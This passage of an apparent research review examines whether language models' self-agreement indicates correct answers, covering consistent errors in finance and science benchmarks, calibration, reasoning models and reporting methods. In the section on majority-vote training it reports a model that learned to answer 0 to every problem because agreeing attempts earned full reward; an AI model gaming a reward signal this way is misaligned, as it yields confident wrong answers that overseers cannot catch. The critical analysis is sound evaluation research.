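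Zhang and colleagues tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four finance data sets. They changed each question in up to ten ways, including paraphrase, translation and reordered options. For each kind of change, they made three variants of the question and compared the answers to the original and the variants. Among wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8, the level they call consistent.

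Their score is one minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum. With four answers, it is 1 if all four match and 0.59 if one differs, with nothing in between, so a threshold of 0.8 requires four identical answers. If a model gives a wrong answer first and each later answer has only an 84% chance of repeating it, all four will match in about 60% of cases. Errors that meet the threshold may therefore be much less consistent than those Tan and colleagues studied.

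The same arithmetic weakens two of the paper's supporting claims. Zhang and colleagues take the rate of consistent errors to be robust because it hardly changes for thresholds between 0.6 and 1, but with four answers it could hardly change. They also report that 77.7% of the consistent errors consisted of identical answers. The remaining 271 errors are exactly as many as came from FinQA, the only data set with free-form answers. The 77.7% figure therefore probably reflects how their program compared written-out numbers, and is little evidence of how firmly the models held their answers.

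Their most useful comparison for wording is between paraphrasing a question and repeating it with varied instructions for reasoning. Consistent errors made up 6.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's results under paraphrase and 5.0% under varied instructions. For GPT 5.5, the figures were 5.3% and 4.9%. Paraphrasing didn't make consistent errors any less common than repeating the question with varied instructions did. The authors work at Vanguard, an investment company, and tested only finance questions, so results could differ in other subjects.

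### When agreement is evidence of correctness

The main defence of agreement is that it often predicts which answers are right. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025) tested this on eleven models and nine reasoning data sets in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*. They sampled 40 answers per question at temperature 0.4 and used the mode share, the fraction of samples that gave the most common answer, as the model's confidence in that answer. They scored this confidence with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better.

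For GPT-4, the mode share scored 0.119, against 0.154 and 0.181 for two ways of asking the model how confident it was. For LLaMA-70B it scored 0.154, against 0.252 for the probability of the generated text. Lower is better, so the mode share did clearly better than the alternatives on both models. But these scores don't show how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones. If a model were right 86% of the time, a forecast of 0.86 for every question would also score 0.12. A separate test on GSM8K measured how well each method sorted right answers from wrong ones, and agreement did more than twice as well as stated confidence.

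Lyu and colleagues also found that larger LLaMA models scored better, and that most of the tested models improved when they wrote out an explanation before answering. Three to five samples already helped, and the benefit levelled off at 15 to 20. Instruction tuning made scores worse, raising Mistral-7B's from 0.183 to 0.216, for example. This is a problem because nearly all the models people use are instruction-tuned.

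Ding's results on harder questions are less favourable. The table shows how often the most common answer was right on GPQA Diamond, first for all questions and then for those with a mode share of at least 0.8.

| Model | All questions | Mode share of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with written reasoning | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% |
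| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 64% |

For every model, high agreement makes a right answer more likely, but the increase is 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 4 for GPT-4.1. The exact Claude figures are uncertain because they rest on 48 questions with ten samples each.

GPT-4.1 was the most self-consistent of the three OpenAI models, with an average mode share of 0.89 against 0.82 for GPT-4.1-mini, but it was no more accurate than GPT-4.1-mini. Claude Opus 4.7 was also more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.6 without being more accurate. Choosing the more self-consistent model would therefore not have improved accuracy in either comparison. Part of the reason is that GPT-4.1 had a mode share of at least 0.8 on 77% of questions, so a high mode share can't separate many of its right answers from wrong ones.

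The number of possible answers also matters. Ding also used AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The rank correlation between mode share and a correct majority answer was higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA Diamond (0.20 to 0.38) for all six combinations of model and prompt. Wrong answers can scatter more widely when there are a thousand possible answers instead of four.

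In the finance study, consistency helped predict whether an answer was right, but most of the errors were still consistent answers. About 94% of the consistent answers were right, compared with 66% of the others. But 90% of all answers were consistent, so the roughly 6% of them that were wrong made up 60% of all errors. If consistency had been unrelated to correctness, that figure would have been about 90%.

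If two models are equally accurate, the more consistent one repeats its mistakes more, which follows from the bias and variance identity in the previous section. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found this pattern with medical errors that clinicians had validated. Among models with similar scores on medical benchmarks, the more self-consistent ones repeated the known errors more often when the case came in a different form. But a single model's consistency on a topic didn't predict how often it made such errors on that topic. The finding therefore applies to comparisons between models and doesn't help identify doubtful answers.

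### Reasoning models

Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. He compared Qwen3 models of two sizes, each with its reasoning mode on and off, on five benchmarks, and sampled eight answers to each problem. He measured pairwise agreement among the wrong answers only, averaged over problems with at least two.

Reasoning raised this agreement in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.13. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on the mathematics set MATH-500 and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA Diamond. The two modes fail on different problems, which could have distorted the comparison, but agreement also rose in all nine comparisons restricted to problems that both modes often got wrong. The consistent direction is more convincing than any single figure, because several of the individual differences could be due to chance. The evidence comes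 from only one family of models.

Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. For majority voting, this roughly cancelled the effect of wrong answers repeating more often. Someone reading a single set of repeated answers would see fewer wrong answers from a reasoning model, but each would be more likely to repeat and so to escape notice.

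Weighting votes by the model's own confidence doesn't solve the problem. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was reliably better than a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

### Checking against other models

A second model can expose an error the first makes consistently if it gives a different answer. But the relabelling argument also applies to agreement between models, since changing the answer key doesn't change their outputs. The check is less useful the more often models make the same mistakes.

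Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Part of this low overlap reflects greater knowledge, since the Llama model is much larger and presumably got many of these questions right. The reason for the disagreement doesn't matter for catching errors, because any different answer flags the question for checking.

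Overlap was higher in the multiple-choice studies. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Ding estimated that their general preferences for certain letters would produce this match only 38% of the time. The counts are small, and a few errors in the answer key would inflate them. On the finance questions, the two models shared 159 consistent errors, 3.5 times as many as Zhang and colleagues expected if errors were independent. Some of that excess must come from questions that are hard for any model.

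The question format can explain why these results differ. Tan and colleagues used questions with free-text answers, where two models' wrong guesses will rarely match. With three options, wrong guesses will match half the time. A second model is therefore a better check on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, and a poor check wherever a misconception is common in the text both models were trained on.

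Tan and colleagues went further. They gave the second model the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's internal activations, and combined it with the probe on the first model. Scores on self-consistent errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. The relabelling argument doesn't apply here, because the probes learned from answers marked right or wrong. The method needs these labels, as well as access to both models' activations, which commercial services rarely give.

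### Raising agreement on purpose

The index doesn't measure whether answers are correct. This matters more when developers train a model to agree with itself than when they only use the index to describe it, because the training reinforces whichever answer the model already gives most often.

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) trains models to answer consistently across 4 to 15 wordings of each item, without using an answer key. The method takes the answer that more than half of the wordings produce and trains the model to give it under every wording. It also brings the model's less confident predictions closer to its confident ones. If no answer has a majority, the method skips the item.

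On average over 11 data sets, pairwise agreement for Qwen2.5-3B rose by 11.6 points and F1 by 8.9. (F1 is a score out of 100 that combines how many of the model's labels are right with how many of the true labels it finds.) Llama-3.2-3B had similar average gains, but they varied a lot between tasks:

| Task for Llama-3.2-3B | Agreement before | Agreement after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
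| StoryCloze (story endings) | 80.7 | 96.1 | 65.0 | 94.2 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 80.9 | 98.9 | 52.2 | 66.8 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 52.3 | 88.8 | 44.7 | 54.6 |
| CB (inference) | 40.0 | 54.4 | 25.0 | 25.2 |
| WiC (word meanings) | 59.5 | 65.1 | 35.4 | 29.8 |

On StoryCloze, training on the majority answer worked very well. On CB, agreement rose by 14 points with almost no gain in F1, and on WiC the model became more consistent but less accurate. Hejabi and colleagues explain that the majority answer, as measured with the Qwen model, was least reliable on CB, WSC and WiC. On WinoGrande, training improved both agreement and F1, but with agreement at 99 and F1 at 67, nearly all the remaining errors must be the same under every wording. Asking each question in several wordings could have revealed many of these errors before training, but would reveal almost none afterwards.

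In reinforcement learning with a majority-vote reward, the model answers a question several times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a widely used training method, then subtracts the average of these rewards from each one and divides by their standard deviation. If a share *v* of the answers matches the most common answer, the average is *v* and the standard deviation is √(*v*(1 − *v*)). Each matching answer therefore gets a weight of √((1 − *v*)/*v*), and every other answer gets −√(*v*/(1 − *v*)).

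If 19 of 20 answers are the same wrong answer and the other is right, each wrong answer gets +0.23 and the right one gets −4.36. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that the penalty for disagreeing grows without limit as the majority approaches 100%, and that the variety of answers collapses. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) offers a proof that training on such a reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether that answer is right or wrong.

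Experiments have produced both milder and more extreme versions of this. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on competition problems using majority votes, and the share of its answers that matched the majority rose much faster than when it trained on the true answers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B learned to give 0 as its final answer to science problems, regardless of the question. On one problem, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sugar but still answered 0. It earned the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

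Majority-vote rewards sometimes work, and the gains on StoryCloze come from the same principle. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when these rewards can replace checked answers, and argues that it depends on whether their errors are shared across a batch of questions. Unrelated errors could largely cancel out, while a shared error, such as a preference for 0, would build up. *JURY-RL* uses the vote only to propose an answer and checks that answer with a formal proof, which limits the method to problems where such a proof is possible.

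Compressing a model can raise agreement too. In an example from *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters gave several different answers, including Jupiter, to paraphrases of "What is the largest planet?", and its mode share was 0.20. After compression, it answered "the sun" in six out of ten cases, so its mode share rose to 0.60.

The example illustrates the danger well but is weak evidence that it is common. The model is tiny, and the paper comes from a company that develops the compression method. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* says that compression made factual answers stable but wrong, yet its results show the average mode share on 50 factual prompts falling from 0.44 to 0.23. The planet question was an exception. The paper's advice never to optimise stability alone is still sound for the reasons above.

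### Combining agreement with accuracy

An obvious remedy is to multiply agreement by accuracy, but the result depends on whether the evaluator averages before or after multiplying. For example, two models might both be always right on five of ten questions and always wrong on the other five. One repeats the same wrong answer each time, while the other gives varying wrong answers, with an agreement of 0.2.

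| | Repeats its errors | Scatters its errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average agreement | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Product of the two averages | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average of the products for each question | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steadily right | 50% | 50% |
| Steadily wrong | 50% | 0% |
| Unsteady | 0% | 50% |

Multiplying average agreement by average accuracy favours the model that repeats its errors, as agreement alone does. Multiplying the two within each question removes that advantage here, because a question with zero accuracy scores zero whatever its agreement.

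Multiplying agreement by accuracy still rewards repeated wrong answers when a model is sometimes right. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on an open-ended question. If its wrong answers never repeat, agreement is 0.16 and the product is 0.06. If they are all the same, agreement is 0.52 and the product is 0.21. The chance that two answers to a question are both right is 0.16 in either case, because it doesn't depend on which wrong answers the model gives. However, this score can't distinguish the two models in the table, and neither can any other score that ignores how the wrong answers are spread.

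### A three-way report

The last three rows of the table do distinguish them. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) propose a report of this kind in *Rethinking Hallucinations*. They measure cross-wording agreement for each question and call the question steady ("prompt-agnostic" in their terms) if agreement is at least 0.8. They then separate the steady questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. They put all other questions in a single class, including those the model got right under the benchmark's usual prompt, because another prompt might have produced a wrong answer.

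The approach can distinguish models that have similar accuracy. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct were both right about 35% of the time. Changing the prompt changed Llama2-13B-Chat's answers to about 60% of questions and Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers to 31%. Llama3-8B-Instruct must therefore have given the same wrong answer across prompts much more often.

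Ganesh and colleagues also compare data sets and conclude that errors on TruthfulQA, which collects popular misconceptions, are mostly steady, while those on Med-HALT are mostly unsteady. That seems plausible, but they changed the order of the worked examples for TruthfulQA and the order of the answer options for Med-HALT. Kamal and colleagues found that option order affects answers far more than other changes do, so this difference in method may explain much of the contrast.

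They also tested four methods for detecting false answers, using average scores from 16 models. The scores differed significantly between steady and unsteady questions in 11 of 12 combinations of method and data set, but they differed significantly between right and wrong answers in only 6. This fits the results for semantic entropy, though a count of significant results is a crude measure of how well a detector works.

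A three-way report can also show progress that would look like a decline if only agreement were measured. When Ganesh and colleagues let models consult Wikipedia, the models got more questions consistently right. But on many questions they had consistently got wrong, their answers began to vary, because different wordings retrieved different documents. A model that is now right half the time on a question it always got wrong before has improved, even though its agreement has fallen.

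The categories depend on the number of answers. With five answers, a threshold of 0.8 requires all five to match, but with twenty it allows two to differ. The report therefore has to state the threshold, the number of answers, and the share of questions the model declined.

Sorting steady answers into right and wrong requires an answer key, so agreement alone cannot do it. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking a small labelled sample before relying on agreement in a new field, then reporting the error rate among steady answers and the share of all errors that those answers contain. In their own data, 5.8% of steady answers were wrong, and these made up 60% of all errors. The sample has to include steady answers chosen at random. Many systems send only unsteady answers to people for review, so reviewers never see the steady errors. Checking 100 steady answers gives a rough estimate. If six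 are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 13%, and if none are, it is probably below 3%.
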